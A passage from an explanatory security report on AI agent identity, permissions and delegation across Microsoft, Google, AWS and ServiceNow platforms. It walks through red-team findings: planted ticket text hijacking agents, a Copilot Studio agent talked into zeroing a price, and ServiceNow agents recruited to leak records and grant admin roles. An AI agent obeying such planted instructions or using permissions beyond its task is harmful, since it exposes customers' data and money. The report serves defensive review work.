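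The public record classifies the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges, which describes the prebuilt agent well but omits the identity faults. Requiring a second factor would have stopped the impersonation regardless of what the agent could do, and using a different secret for each customer would have limited the effect of a leak to one customer.

### Proving identity without a stored secret

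A fixed secret is a poor proof of identity because any program with a copy can pass for the original. Workload identity replaces the secret with a check on the running program. The main open standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and SPIRE is the software that usually implements it. If the retailer ran the support agent on its own servers, the process would be roughly this:

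1. An administrator registers a name for the agent, along with properties that the genuine program must have, such as the system account it runs under and the exact container image, which is the packaged copy of its code.
2. When the agent starts, it requests an identity from a SPIRE component on the same machine. It presents no password.
3. SPIRE inspects the running process and compares it with the registered properties. A different program on the same machine would not match.
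4. SPIRE issues a short-lived identity document, either a certificate or a signed token, and renews it automatically.
5. When the agent connects to the order database, each side checks the other's certificate, and the two open an encrypted connection.

Developers then have no long-lived key to paste into a configuration file. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE with OAuth in production.

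The encrypted connection covers only one leg of the journey, though. If a gateway stands between the agent and the database, the database has a secure connection to the gateway and no direct proof of which agent is behind it. The agent can send a token through the gateway, but someone could copy an ordinary token, perhaps from a log file, and use it. A proof-of-possession token deals with copying:

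1. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private key to itself.
2. The identity provider ties the agent's token to the matching public key.
3. For every request, the agent uses the private key to sign details such as the address, the type of request and the time.
4. The receiving system accepts the request only if both the token and the signature are valid.

If an agent must sign each request with a private key, a thief who finds its token in a log can't sign new requests, and an old signature is valid only for the request it was made for. One version of this technique, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), is a published internet standard. It doesn't protect against an attacker who manipulates the agent, because the agent's software will sign harmful requests too.

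SPIFFE depends on control of the machines where programs run, and, as South points out, other organisations can't see those machines. The retailer's delivery company can't inspect the retailer's servers, so it needs some other reason to trust an identity issued there. The retailer has the same problem with agents on Copilot Studio because Microsoft runs the servers, so the platform has to supply those agents' identities.

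### Which agents get an identity from Microsoft

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives AI agents their own kind of account in Entra. It became generally available in April 2026, according to devicebase's *General Availability* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's release note, and every Entra customer can use the basic platform.

In Copilot Studio, Agent ID began as an optional preview in November 2025. Microsoft says that the platform started creating identities automatically for new agents on March 18, 2026, though organisations could still opt out. That option has since ended. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*, a news report from November 30, found that Microsoft's pages give conflicting dates for when it ended, either May or July. A reviewer can expect any Copilot Studio agent made since July to have an Agent ID, and should check whether those made between March and July have one.

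Older agents may authenticate through a service principal, the kind of account that Entra gives to ordinary applications, so policies and logs designed for agents don't cover them. In June 2026, Microsoft offered no way to convert these agents, and republishing one didn't give it an Agent ID. The customer had to build a new agent and reconnect its channels, data sources and workflows by hand.

Microsoft advised against doing this for heavily used agents because it could break Teams channels and other connections that depended on the old account. As a result, the busiest old agents were the most likely to keep the old kind of identity. KBY Technologies reports that Microsoft began a gradual self-service migration on August 24 and intends to move the remaining agents in a future update. Until then, the retailer has to look up which kind of identity each older agent uses.

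Agents made with the simpler Agent Builder are also left out. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* says they currently don't use or need an Agent ID.

An Agent ID doesn't necessarily change the login that an agent's tools use. Copilot Studio has a separate setting for each tool's credentials, so an agent with its own ID can presumably still query a database with its maker's credentials. A reviewer who checks only for an Agent ID in the directory could miss the agent's most important credential.

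Some of the controls also cost extra. Conditional Access, Entra's system of rules for allowing or blocking sign-ins, covers agents only if the organisation has the right licences, such as Microsoft 365 E7. Without those licences, according to KBY Technologies, administrators can see agents' identities but can't apply the rules to them. Even with the licences, the rules don't apply when an agent uses an API key, so a forgotten key can let an agent bypass them. An agent that has its own user account needs a separate rule, because rules for human users don't cover it.

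In November, Microsoft (2026) released a preview of just-in-time access for AI agents, which grants an agent a privileged role only while it is needed. Microsoft also has workflows that transfer responsibility for an agent when its sponsor, the person accountable for it, changes jobs or leaves. The retailer could use these alongside the expiry dates in its register.

Otsuka and colleagues object that strict identity requirements push agents out of sight, as others say of bans. Copilot Studio gives each agent an identity automatically, without the maker applying for one, so at least on that platform the requirement gives nobody a reason to go elsewhere.

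Agent ID also extends to agents on other companies' clouds. Microsoft publishes instructions for securing an agent on Amazon Bedrock and describes ways to connect agents on Google Cloud. AgentCore already manages credentials for the agents it runs, so an agent there could have one identity in Amazon's system and another in Microsoft's. The register should list both, since disabling one may leave the other working. South warned in 2025 that with separate vendor systems, agents could need dozens of identities.

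### What the standards already cover

The retailer can give its support agent a delegated token without waiting for new standards. South concludes that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent stays within one organisation's systems and acts while the user is present. Most of what the support agent does for a signed-in customer meets both conditions. The standards for token exchange and DPoP are also finished. If such an agent still uses a shared key, the reasons are more likely to be cost, old software and habit than missing standards.

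The standards are weaker where an agent works across organisations, acts long after the user has left, or passes a task to other agents. MCP has a gap even within one company. It uses OAuth between the agent's software and an MCP server, but when South wrote, it had no full standard for how that server should then sign in to a system such as Salesforce. Developers often wrote their own code for this step, so the reviewer has to examine each server. Some MCP servers also let any program register itself and receive a client ID, which distinguishes it from other programs but doesn't link it to an accountable person or company.

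A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, combines SPIFFE, proof-of-possession tokens and OAuth for agents, and ties each agent to a responsible owner. As of April 2026 it was an individual submission to a working group, and Otsuka and colleagues found that its security section still read "TODO Security". The draft may have changed since then, but a company that built on the April text would have been relying on an unfinished specification.

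The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper covering five areas: agent authentication, authorization, proof of who did what, controls on prompt injection, and governance. Another initiative, launched the same month, aims to develop standards that would let different companies' agents work together. The concept paper raises useful questions, but Otsuka and colleagues note that it gives no implementation guidance. The retailer can't use it to configure a system or ask a vendor to prove compliance with it.

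Otsuka and colleagues take a much darker view of the whole field than South does. They say that identity systems built for humans have "collapsed" under the weight of agents, and that agents need infrastructure designed from first principles. They identify five gaps:

- **Intent:** no credential shows why an agent is acting as it is.
- **Delegation:** no deployed standard proves the original user's authority after several handovers.
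- **Integrity:** an agent's identity can remain valid after someone hijacks the agent, and many copies of an agent can present the same credential.
- **Oversight:** organisations set rules for agents that they don't monitor.
- **Cost:** nobody has good measurements of what constant checking would cost for a large number of agents.

The gaps are real, but "collapsed" is too strong. Otsuka and colleagues themselves say that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well, and they cite Block's working system. Their case is much more convincing for long chains of agents and agents that cross company boundaries than for one agent looking up an order in its own company's database.

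### What authentication cannot establish

The most basic objection to relying on identity controls is that they don't establish an agent's intent. Authentication shows which agent is calling, but that agent can still exceed its instructions a moment later. If planted text in a ticket takes over the support agent, its certificate stays valid, its signatures pass, and its token still names the right customer. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to include a fingerprint of the model in the agent's identity, so that changing the model would invalidate the identity. This could expose a substituted model, but it wouldn't detect planted text, which steers an agent without changing the model.

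The objection is correct, and it applies to people too. An employee with a valid badge can commit fraud. Companies respond by limiting what each person can do, dividing sensitive tasks and keeping records, rather than by trying to verify each employee's intentions. Each of these measures requires knowing who the person is.

How much identity checks help depends on the attack. In BodySnatcher, properly verifying the user would have stopped the attack at the start. When planted text makes the support agent request a neighbour's order, authentication doesn't prevent the request, but a database that checks the "sub" claim can refuse it. If the planted text instead makes the agent report that a $30 kettle cost $300, identity checks don't catch the error, because the customer and the agent are both genuine and she is entitled to ask for a refund.

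With a separate identity, the retailer can also stop a misbehaving agent by disabling that identity. This may not work immediately, because tokens that the identity provider has already issued can keep working until they expire. The Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol lets the provider notify other systems as soon as it withdraws access, but only systems that subscribe to these notices will react. As another safeguard, South suggests limiting a credential to a fixed number of operations. If the support agent's token were good for five order lookups, a hijacked agent could make only five before it needed a new token, however fast it worked. A person or monitoring system would still have to detect the problem before the agent got its next token.

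Otsuka and colleagues ask whether intent can ever be proven cryptographically, and they suspect that human governance may have to take over from technical checks at this point. They may be right, but the retailer can stop the $300 refund without proving the support agent's intent if its payment system looks up what the kettle cost and rejects any larger refund.

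## Measuring and reducing what an agent may do

A refund cap works because it stops the support agent from requesting more than the customer paid, which it never needed to do. The reviewer's next job is to find the agent's other unnecessary permissions. The register lists the agent's purpose and the account it runs under, and that account can usually do much more than the purpose requires.

### Granted, used and needed

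A reviewer can count the permissions granted to an agent's account, the permissions its logs show it has used, and the permissions its task requires. The platform can usually supply the first two counts. The third takes judgement because it depends on what the business wants the agent to do.

Suppose the support agent's account allows 40 operations, such as reading an order, sending an email or changing a delivery address. The reviewer and the head of support go through the agent's work and conclude that it needs 11 of them. According to the logs, the agent used 10 operations in the past 90 days, including 9 of the 11 it needs.

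| | Needed | Not needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not used | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 11 | 29 | 40 |

The agent has been granted 40 operations but needs only 11, so 29, or nearly three quarters, are excess. Removing every operation the agent hasn't used would eliminate 28 of those 29, but it would also remove 2 that the agent needs. Those two might be sending a product recall notice and passing a complaint to the legal department, which come up a few times a year. The remaining unneeded operation might be opening a customer's full purchase history when the order in the ticket would be enough.

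Agents sometimes use permissions they don't need. In one scenario of Goel's experiment, tools for reading and writing files were enough for the task, but the agent executed system commands in four of ten runs. A reviewer who looked only at usage would have concluded that the agent needed those commands. Usage logs also include anything an attacker has already made the agent do.

The logs are still a good place to start. The retailer can immediately remove the 28 operations that are neither used nor needed, but should discuss the other three cells of the table with the agent's owner. It can then run a copy of the agent with only the 11 operations, record every request that fails, and decide whether it was legitimate. A kitchenware shop should run the test through the weeks after Christmas, when returns peak.

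Counting operations gives only a rough measure, because reading one order and deleting every customer record each count as one. The blast radius, which is everything someone could read, change or destroy if the agent were compromised, matters more. The reviewer therefore has to check which records and fields each operation covers.

Predefined roles are a common source of excess permissions. A role is a named bundle of permissions that an administrator can assign in one step. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* says that its predefined roles often contain more permissions than a customer needs, and recommends custom roles. An administrator in a hurry will probably pick the predefined one. Some agent platforms assign an account by default, so nobody has to choose.

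### Google's default account

Vertex AI is Google's cloud service for building AI systems. Its Agent Engine, which Google now calls Agent Runtime, runs agents. A project is Google's unit for grouping a customer's resources. By default, the agents in a project run under a service agent, a service account that Google creates and manages.

*Double Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, examines what this account could do. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that revealed the account's credentials. Using those credentials themselves, they could read everything in every storage bucket in the customer's project. If the retailer kept product photos and payroll files in one project, an agent that only answered questions about saucepans could have read the payroll files.

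The same credentials gave access to some of Google's private software images. Google confirmed that other controls prevented the account from altering production images, so the researchers had not found a way to tamper with other customers' agents.

The default OAuth scopes were also too broad. They covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't edit them. However, an agent would also have needed a separate permission to open someone's mail. Google doesn't grant that permission by default, so this risk would become real only if an administrator later granted it.

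Unit 42 controlled the agent's code from the start. An outsider would first have had to get malicious code into an agent or take one over. The demonstration therefore shows the size of the blast radius but gives little evidence of how likely a compromise would be.

Google responded by documenting more clearly which accounts Vertex AI uses and advising customers to replace the default account with their own. It also changed the deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work.

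Google has since added a better option, the agent identity, which Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* recommends. Each identity belongs to one agent and starts with permission to write logs, call models, and use that agent's own sessions, memories and sandboxes. The *agent identity overview* says developers can't create long-lived keys for these identities. *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that their tokens don't work outside the agent's own runtime unless the developer opts out of that protection. That restriction would have made credentials like those in the demonstration useless elsewhere.

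The shared service agent is still the default, however, and a reviewer of any agent that uses it has to look up what that account can currently do. Google reports an "effective identity" for each agent, which shows whether the agent has its own identity or uses a service account.

### A service that works as intended

Other routes to the same account start with an employee who has few permissions. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), written for the security company XM Cyber, reported two of them on January 15.

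In the first, people with permission to update an agent could change its code, and the new code would run as the service agent. This gave them access to all the project's chat sessions, its agents' memories and the contents of its storage buckets, even if their own accounts could read none of these.

The second concerned Ray on Vertex AI, a service for spreading large AI computations over many machines. Someone with the read-only Viewer role could get full administrative control of the cluster's main machine, and from there use the credentials of another service agent. Those credentials gave read and write access to storage buckets and to BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, but limits on the token blocked attempts to change other accounts' permissions.

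Google replied that both services were "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. Shparaga and Hasson advised customers to restrict both permissions themselves.

Google has a reasonable case on the first route, because on any platform, whoever can replace a program's code can do whatever the program can do. But an administrator who lets a contractor update one agent may not realise that this also gives the contractor access to every customer's chat history. Agents with their own identities largely avoid this problem, because each can open only its own sessions and memories. The second route is much harder to defend, because administrators expect a role called Viewer to be read-only, and this one let people overwrite company data.

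Google treated a similar fault in another product, its chatbot-building platform Dialogflow CX, as a vulnerability. Developers can add their own code to these chatbots. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) reports that all the agents in a project ran this code in one shared environment with excessive privileges. Researchers at the security company Varonis found that someone with basic permissions could use one agent to control all the others, read chat logs and steal credentials. Google patched the flaw between April and June 2026. Customers still have to check their existing agents for unauthorized code, since the patch doesn't show whether anyone had already used the flaw.

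### Amazon's starter toolkit

AWS provided a starter toolkit that could set up an agent on AgentCore with a few commands. If the developer didn't supply a role for the agent, the toolkit created one. Unit 42 found that this role applied to the whole AWS account where it should have applied to a single agent. It allowed any agent to:

- read and alter the memories of every other agent in the account
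- download every container image, including those of unrelated software
- run code in every code interpreter, a tool in which agents execute programs
- call every other agent

Code interpreters and other agents could give an agent permissions that its own role didn't list. A code interpreter has a separate role, so an agent with little access could run code in an interpreter that had much more. It could also ask a more privileged agent to do something for it.

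Even with permission to read another agent's memory, an agent needed the memory's identifier, which is hard to guess. Unit 42's researchers downloaded another agent's image and found the identifier in one of its files. The permission to download images therefore removed the only obstacle to reading the memory. A reviewer who looked at each permission separately might have considered the memories fairly safe.

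Unit 42 reported this on November 17, 2025, and AWS sent clarifications on January 28, 2026. AWS agreed that the roles don't follow least privilege and said they "should never be used in a production system". It added a warning to the documentation that the roles are for development and testing.

A warning like this is easy to miss because the agent already works and can move to production without any change to its role. New documentation also doesn't change the roles that the toolkit has already created, so the reviewer has to look for those in the account. They are easy to find by name, since each begins with "AmazonBedrockAgentCoreSDKRuntime", according to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*.

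AWS now recommends a different tool for new projects, the AgentCore CLI. The sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* doesn't include access to other agents' memories, interpreters or runtimes, which removes most of the access Unit 42 found. The role still lets an agent download images from every repository in the account. For production, AWS shows a narrower version limited to one repository and two models.

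The same sample role also lets a program obtain a token for a user by supplying a user identifier as plain text, without proof from an identity provider. AWS advises denying this permission in production systems that have signed tokens for their users, but a developer who copies the sample gets it anyway. BodySnatcher involved a similar flaw with email addresses, although here the caller must already have access to the AWS account.

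### Excess in a single field

All of these roles covered too many objects. An agent can also have too much access to an object that it does need.

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test agent for a travel company. Tenable, which sells security software, built the agent in Copilot Studio and connected it to a SharePoint list of invented bookings and card numbers. The agent let customers book a trip, get a summary of it, and change details such as the dates or the number of guests.

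To make these changes, the agent needed permission to update a booking. In SharePoint this permission covered every field, including the price. The researchers got the agent to change a trip's price from $1,000 to $0, despite the restrictive instructions they had given it. Instructions only influence what the model proposes, and SharePoint accepted the update because the agent's account was allowed to make it.

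In the retailer's table, "update a booking" would count among the 11 needed operations, not the 29 excess ones, even though changing one of its fields could cost the company money on every order. The reviewer has to split such an operation into the fields that the agent may change and those it may only read.

The summary tool fetches one record at a time, and Tenable chose it expecting that each customer would see only one booking. When the researchers asked for several bookings, the agent ran the tool several times and returned the card details for each booking. The tool limited the number of records per call, but as with the neighbour's order, nothing checked whose records they were.

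Tenable's remedies are all changes for the customer to make. It recommends limiting which fields the agent can update, even if the customer has to split up its data. The travel company could keep prices and card numbers in a separate list that the agent can't change, and let ordinary software calculate the total. This takes more work than giving the agent a firmer instruction, but the protection still holds when someone rephrases the request.

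### Agents and tools that people share

An agent's permissions can also give its users access they don't otherwise have. Goel describes a company-wide agent that helps developers and runs under the company's own credentials. A developer who has no access to a code repository can get the code without breaking into anything, by asking the agent to fetch it. An attacker who takes over that developer's account gets the same extra access.

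According to Glean, which sells a workplace search and agent platform, when a builder attaches a service credential to an agent, the agent runs with one fixed set of permissions for everyone who invokes it. This is useful because an administrator chooses the permissions deliberately and the agent's actions appear under its own name.

Through a shared agent, a user can effectively do anything that either the user or the agent's account is allowed to do. With on-behalf-of delegation, the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. Suppose a temp in the retailer's warehouse may see stock levels and the support agent may see customers' addresses. The temp can see both through the shared agent, but no addresses through the delegated one.

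Where delegation isn't possible, the retailer should compare the agent's permissions with those of the least privileged person who can invoke it. If the agent can do things that person can't, the retailer can reduce the agent's access or restrict who can invoke it.

MCP servers can combine permissions in much the same way. Otsuka and colleagues list several weaknesses in how the protocol handles authorization:

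- An agent that has signed in to a server can use every tool there, because the protocol has no separate check for each tool.
- The tools share the server's own access, so a harmless-looking request to one of them can cause a sensitive action.
- Anyone who compromises the server gets the permissions of all its tools combined.
- Agents can see descriptions of tools that they have no reason to know about.
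- A tool call carries no proof of the user's consent or the policy decision behind it.

Suppose the retailer's developers put order lookup, email and customer account deletion on one server because all three concern customers. The support agent needs only the first two, but once it signs in, it can use all three. If the descriptions of all three go into the model's input, a planted instruction in a ticket could refer to the deletion tool by name. Grouping tools this way may be how the support agent came to have 40 operations, since nobody would have chosen them individually.

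Signing in with OAuth doesn't solve this alone, but the retailer could put the deletion tool on a separate server with its own sign-in, or send all calls through a gateway, such as AgentCore's, that checks each tool.

### What each remedy costs and how it fails

| Remedy | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A custom account or identity for each agent | Working out and maintaining each agent's permissions | Agents come to share the account, or staff keep adding to it |
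| Grants for one task that expire | A system to issue them, and some delay | The damage takes less time than the grant lasts |
| An allow-list enforced outside the model | Rules for every tool, and testing when tools change | A rule contains a mistake, or a permitted action does harm |
| Human approval | Staff time and waiting | People approve by reflex |
| Rapid revocation | Interrupted work | Nobody notices in time, or another credential still works |

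Google and AWS both recommend replacing a broad default account with a custom one. The hard part is deciding which permissions it needs. AWS notes that no single least-privilege policy fits every project deployed with its CLI, because each project uses different resources. The first version will probably lack a permission the agent needs, and if the agent fails outside working hours, staff will be under strong pressure to grant it full access.

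A custom account loses this benefit when several agents share it. If the retailer makes one account for its support, stock and marketing agents, that account needs the permissions of all three, and each agent gets them all. The same happens when administrators add roles to Google's default account. Google Cloud explains how to do this if an agent needs more roles, but its *Managing access for deployed agents* says that deployed agents can access everything their service account can. Every agent that uses the default account therefore gets any role added for one of them.

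Google also offers principal access boundaries, which restrict an agent to a chosen set of resources regardless of any other permissions it has or is later granted. The retailer could use one to keep all its agents out of the project that holds payroll. Agents could still have the wrong access for their tasks, but the boundary would limit what a mistaken grant could expose.

Temporary permissions suit operations that an agent needs only occasionally. When there is a recall, the head of support could allow the support agent to send the recall notice for one day. Replacing the permanent permission in this way would reduce the agent's permanent list from 11 operations to 10.

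For routine work, software can issue a grant for each task. Otsuka and colleagues describe token vaults, which keep the real credentials and give the agent only a reference to them. When the agent needs to call a service, the vault either makes the call itself or returns a short-lived token for that one call. Someone who steals the reference doesn't get the password or key. But every agent depends on the vault, so a fault there stops all of them.

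Short-lived grants limit how long an attacker can use them, but an agent can read thousands of records in a few minutes, so grants also need to be narrow. If the model can request any grant, text planted by an attacker can make it request a broad one. Ordinary code should set the grant's scope instead, for example by taking the order number from the signed-in customer's account and allowing the agent to read only that order.

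An allow-list names the tools an agent may use and blocks the rest. It has to be enforced outside the model, because the model can fail to follow a list in its instructions, as Tenable's travel agent showed. Google Cloud describes a gateway that enforces access policies when agents call other systems, and AgentCore's policy service does a similar job.

Goel tested an allow-list in the scenario where the agent ran unnecessary system commands. Unsafe runs fell from four in ten to none, while successful runs fell from seven in ten to six. The drop in unsafe runs was almost guaranteed, since an agent can't run commands through a tool it doesn't have. The drop in successful runs is more useful for judging how much the list hinders the agent, but a difference of one run could easily be chance. The test suggests that a tight list needn't ruin an agent's work, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate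 of how many more tasks the agent would fail.

The rules also have to be correct. Google Cloud publishes a sample policy whose stated purpose is to stop agents from creating or deleting storage buckets. The policy blocks deleting buckets and creating roles, but it doesn't block creating buckets. A company that copied it would wrongly believe that its agents couldn't create buckets. The retailer should test each rule by having an agent attempt the forbidden action in a safe environment. Even if every rule is correct, two permitted actions can do harm together, such as reading a customer's record and then sending an email.

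Goel rates human approval highest for security on sensitive operations and lowest for the agent's autonomy. But it is hard to sustain when there are many steps to approve. If the retailer gets 600 tickets a day, the agent takes five steps on each, and a person spends 20 seconds approving every step, the approvals would take almost 17 hours a day. Staff would soon be approving by reflex, as South warned. Otsuka and colleagues similarly conclude that sending prompts to people's phones can't keep up with autonomous agents.

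If the retailer instead required approval only for refunds above $100, and there were 12 a day, staff could spend two minutes on each and finish in 24 minutes. Approval is therefore most useful after the other remedies have reduced the number of risky actions. It is a poor substitute for them, because a company that gives its agent 40 operations and has a person watch them all is relying on that person's attention.

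The information shown to the approver is just as important. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, a hijacked agent can describe a $300 refund for a $30 kettle as routine. The screen should take the price and the customer's name directly from the order system. The approver must also be someone other than the requester; the prebuilt agent in BodySnatcher mistakenly let the same person do both. Approval doesn't prevent errors in operations that someone has already approved, so a general permission to "email customers" would cover every later email, including bad ones. The retailer could check whether its staff still read the requests by occasionally including a refund that they ought to refuse.

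Revoking an agent's access is a last resort. When agents share an account or key, revoking it stops all of them. Token vaults make revocation simpler, because cancelling the one agent's reference is enough.

Companies often have more to revoke than they expect. Google's platform stores keys for outside services in one place for the whole project, and several agents can use the same key. If a hijacked agent has read one of these keys, the company has to replace it at the outside service and then update every other agent that uses it.

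Revocation also depends on someone noticing the problem, and SC Media says that the attack on Dialogflow CX was nearly undetectable in Google's logs. Even when a company does revoke access, it can't undo what has already happened, such as an email being sent or a customer's address being disclosed.

The retailer could at least practise once a quarter by picking an agent, cutting off all its access, timing how long this takes and checking that none of its old credentials still work. The first attempt will probably reveal a key that isn't in the register. It may also reveal a refund request that the support agent sent a minute before losing its access, which the finance agent can still pay because it has its own credentials.

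## Checking what happens when agents pass work to one another

Disabling the support agent doesn't recall a refund request it has already sent. Reviewers therefore have to examine the handovers between agents as well as each agent separately.

### Drawing the delegation map

A delegation map shows which people and agents can pass work to which others, and with what authority. The reviewer can draw one from the register and the platforms' settings:

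1. Draw a box for every person, agent, tool and shared memory.
2. Draw an arrow wherever one box can send a request or a piece of text to another. Include connections that the platform allows by default, even if nobody has used them.
3. Label each arrow with the permissions that apply, the text that crosses and what the receiver checks.
4. Mark every point where text from outside the company comes in, and every action that nobody can undo.
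5. Follow each path from those entry points to those actions.

Suppose the retailer has an Irish branch, where a support clerk can also give the support agent instructions. The clerk may approve refunds of up to €200, and the finance agent may pay refunds of up to €5,000. The main arrows would be:

| Arrow | Permissions that apply | Text that crosses | What the receiver checks |
|---|---|---|---|
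| Customer to support agent | The customer's, if she has signed in | The ticket | Her sign-in |
| Clerk to support agent | The clerk's (refunds up to €200) | The clerk's instruction | The clerk's sign-in |
| Support agent to finance agent | The finance agent's own (refunds up to €5,000) | A refund request written by the model | That the support agent sent it |
| Finance agent to payment system | The finance agent's own | Amount and payee | That the refund is no more than the purchase price |
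| Support agent to shared memory | The support agent's | Notes on the case | Nothing |
| Shared memory to finance agent | The finance agent's | The same notes | Nothing |

The reviewer can use a map like this to look for four faults: permissions that expand when one agent hands work to another, a low-privilege agent that gets a more privileged one to act for it, malicious text that reaches agents through shared memory, and errors that spread from agent to agent.

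### A €200 limit that becomes €5,000

A customer returns a €900 oven, and the clerk tells the support agent to refund it, though the clerk isn't allowed to approve this refund alone. The support agent passes the request to the finance agent, which checks the amount against its own limit rather than the clerk's and pays. The payment system's price check doesn't stop the refund, because the oven did cost €900.

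Scope attenuation is the rule that each handover of authority may narrow permissions but never widen them. To apply it, the retailer takes the intersection of the two scopes, which is whatever both the clerk and the finance agent may do:

| | Clerk | Finance agent | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | €200 | €5,000 | €200 |
| Actions | Read orders, issue refunds | Issue refunds, pay suppliers | Issue refunds |

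If the platform allows only what both the clerk and the finance agent are permitted to do, the finance agent refuses the €900 refund and a manager has to approve it. If the platform checks only the finance agent's permissions, the clerk's limit rises to €5,000, which is 25 times the €200 the company meant to allow.

The finance agent has to get the clerk's limit from a source that the support agent's model can't rewrite, such as a signed token. If the limit arrives in the text of the request, a sentence planted in a ticket could change it. The retailer also needs a running total of refunds, since 25 refunds of €200 add up to €5,000 even if each one is within the limit.

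Some requests don't come from employees. A customer can ask for a refund but has no authority to approve one, so limiting the agents to permissions she also has would block every refund. The retailer has to set a separate starting limit for customer requests, perhaps €50, and narrow it as agents pass the request along.

Google DeepMind's framework *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends narrowing permissions in the same way whenever an agent delegates part of its task. It also suggests separate rules for which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent can be competent to use a permission without being able to judge which other agents should have it.

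### Why a token can record the chain without narrowing it

The obvious place for the €200 limit is the on-behalf-of token, which already identifies the user and the agent. The token-exchange standard allows nested "act" claims, so a token could identify the clerk as the subject, the finance agent as the current actor and the support agent as an earlier actor.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that recording a chain doesn't narrow the permissions passed along it. The scope is in a separate claim, and the standard doesn't define how it should shrink at each handover. If the retailer's identity provider gives the finance agent its full refund scope whenever the agent presents a valid token, the new token will list everyone in the chain correctly and still allow a €5,000 refund.

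Another OAuth standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token carry more detailed permissions, presumably including a maximum amount. The retailer's own software would have to keep the lower maximum at every exchange, and the payment system would have to enforce it.

This is harder to do in general because there is no deployed standard for proving authority across several handovers. Otsuka and colleagues point out that services also have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. If one system has a permission called "small refunds" and another has one called "payments, write", a program can't tell which is narrower unless someone has written the comparison down. The retailer can do that for its own few systems, but two companies whose agents call each other would have to agree on the comparison.

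Security specialists regard this as urgent. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field should work on, and the group ranked permission frameworks for agents' interactions third in importance. The group was small, and one co-author's company sells oversight tools for agents.

### ServiceNow agents that recruit one another

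Narrowing a user's authority doesn't help when a chain of agents is acting with the wrong user's authority. AppOmni described how this could happen on ServiceNow some weeks before it published BodySnatcher, and The Hacker News (2025) covered the finding in November.

ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find and call one another without a workflow that links them. If an agent can't finish a task, an orchestrator searches for another agent that can. This requires three conditions, all of which held by default when AppOmni tested them:

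- The language model supports agent discovery.
- The agents belong to the same team, which happens automatically when an administrator deploys them to the same channel.
- The agents are "discoverable", a setting that ServiceNow turns on when someone publishes an agent.

Aaron Costello set up two of ServiceNow's prebuilt agents so that only an administrator could use them. One categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He created an ordinary user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and put hostile instructions in one of that user's tickets. When the administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, it called the second, which copied the contents of a protected ticket into the ordinary user's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the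 administrator role and to email data out.

Scope attenuation would not have stopped this, because the agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who started the conversation, and the administrator was entitled to read both tickets. The attacker supplied only text, so the attacker's own low permissions did not limit what the agents could do.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello agrees that "it isn't a bug in the AI" and blames the default settings. There is therefore no patch to install, and customers have to change the configuration themselves.

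AppOmni recommends putting agents in separate teams so that a harmless agent can't reach a powerful one. Splitting a team of ten discoverable agents into two teams of five cuts the number of possible connections between agents from 90 to 40, counting each direction separately.

AppOmni also recommends supervised mode, which requires the user to approve each action, for tools that change records or send email. Approval is more useful here than it was in BodySnatcher because the administrator, not the attacker, sees the request. The administrator still has to notice that a request to categorise a ticket has turned into an update to its text. Finally, AppOmni suggests monitoring agents for such changes of purpose, which is sensible, though AppOmni sells a product that does this.

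### The dispute over Connected Agents

Microsoft's Copilot Studio has a similar feature, Connected Agents, which was unveiled in 2025. A maker who has built an email-sending agent can let other agents use it, so that nobody has to rebuild it. Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* reports that the feature is on by default for every new agent.

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells agent security, demonstrated the risk with a customer-support agent that sends email from its owner's mailbox. A departing employee connects his own agent to it and uses it to send messages that appear to come from customer support. Copilot Studio doesn't show the owner which agents have connected, so the reviewer can't complete this part of the map from the support agent's settings alone.

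Asked about the default, a Microsoft spokesperson told ZDNET that turning the feature off universally "would break core scenarios" for customers whose agents work together (*Microsoft and ServiceNow's exploitable agents reveal a growing — and preventable*, 2026). Microsoft advised makers to disable it before publishing any agent with unauthenticated tools or sensitive knowledge. Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, also said it "isn't a vulnerability", but called it an "unfortunate mishap that creates risk". Zenity had seen no real attacks.

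Zenity Labs writes that all other agents in the same environment can invoke an agent that has the setting on, and that makers should assume the entire internet can reach it. But according to Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent*, the person making the connection must own the agent or have it shared with them. Under that rule, the whole internet could reach the agent only if someone with access connected it to an agent that is open to the public.

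That condition makes the default less dangerous than Zenity's advice suggests, but sharing too widely is a common enough mistake that Microsoft put it on its own list of misconfigurations. Microsoft's reply also doesn't quite answer the criticism, because Microsoft could keep the feature but have it off by default for new agents. Makers who wanted to share an agent could turn it on with one click, and no existing connection would break.

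Microsoft's documentation still described the open default in April 2026. The company has worked on the related problem of borrowed logins, which causes much of the harm in Zenity's example. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it was developing a control to stop makers from sharing agents that rely on unsafe identities, such as maker credentials. A notice that itelio republished gives July 24 as the date of the public preview. In another roadmap entry that month, Microsoft (2026) described a way for administrators to block maker credentials. With these controls on, a connected agent would be much less likely to give others access to its owner's mailbox, even if the connection stayed open.

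### What an agent card proves

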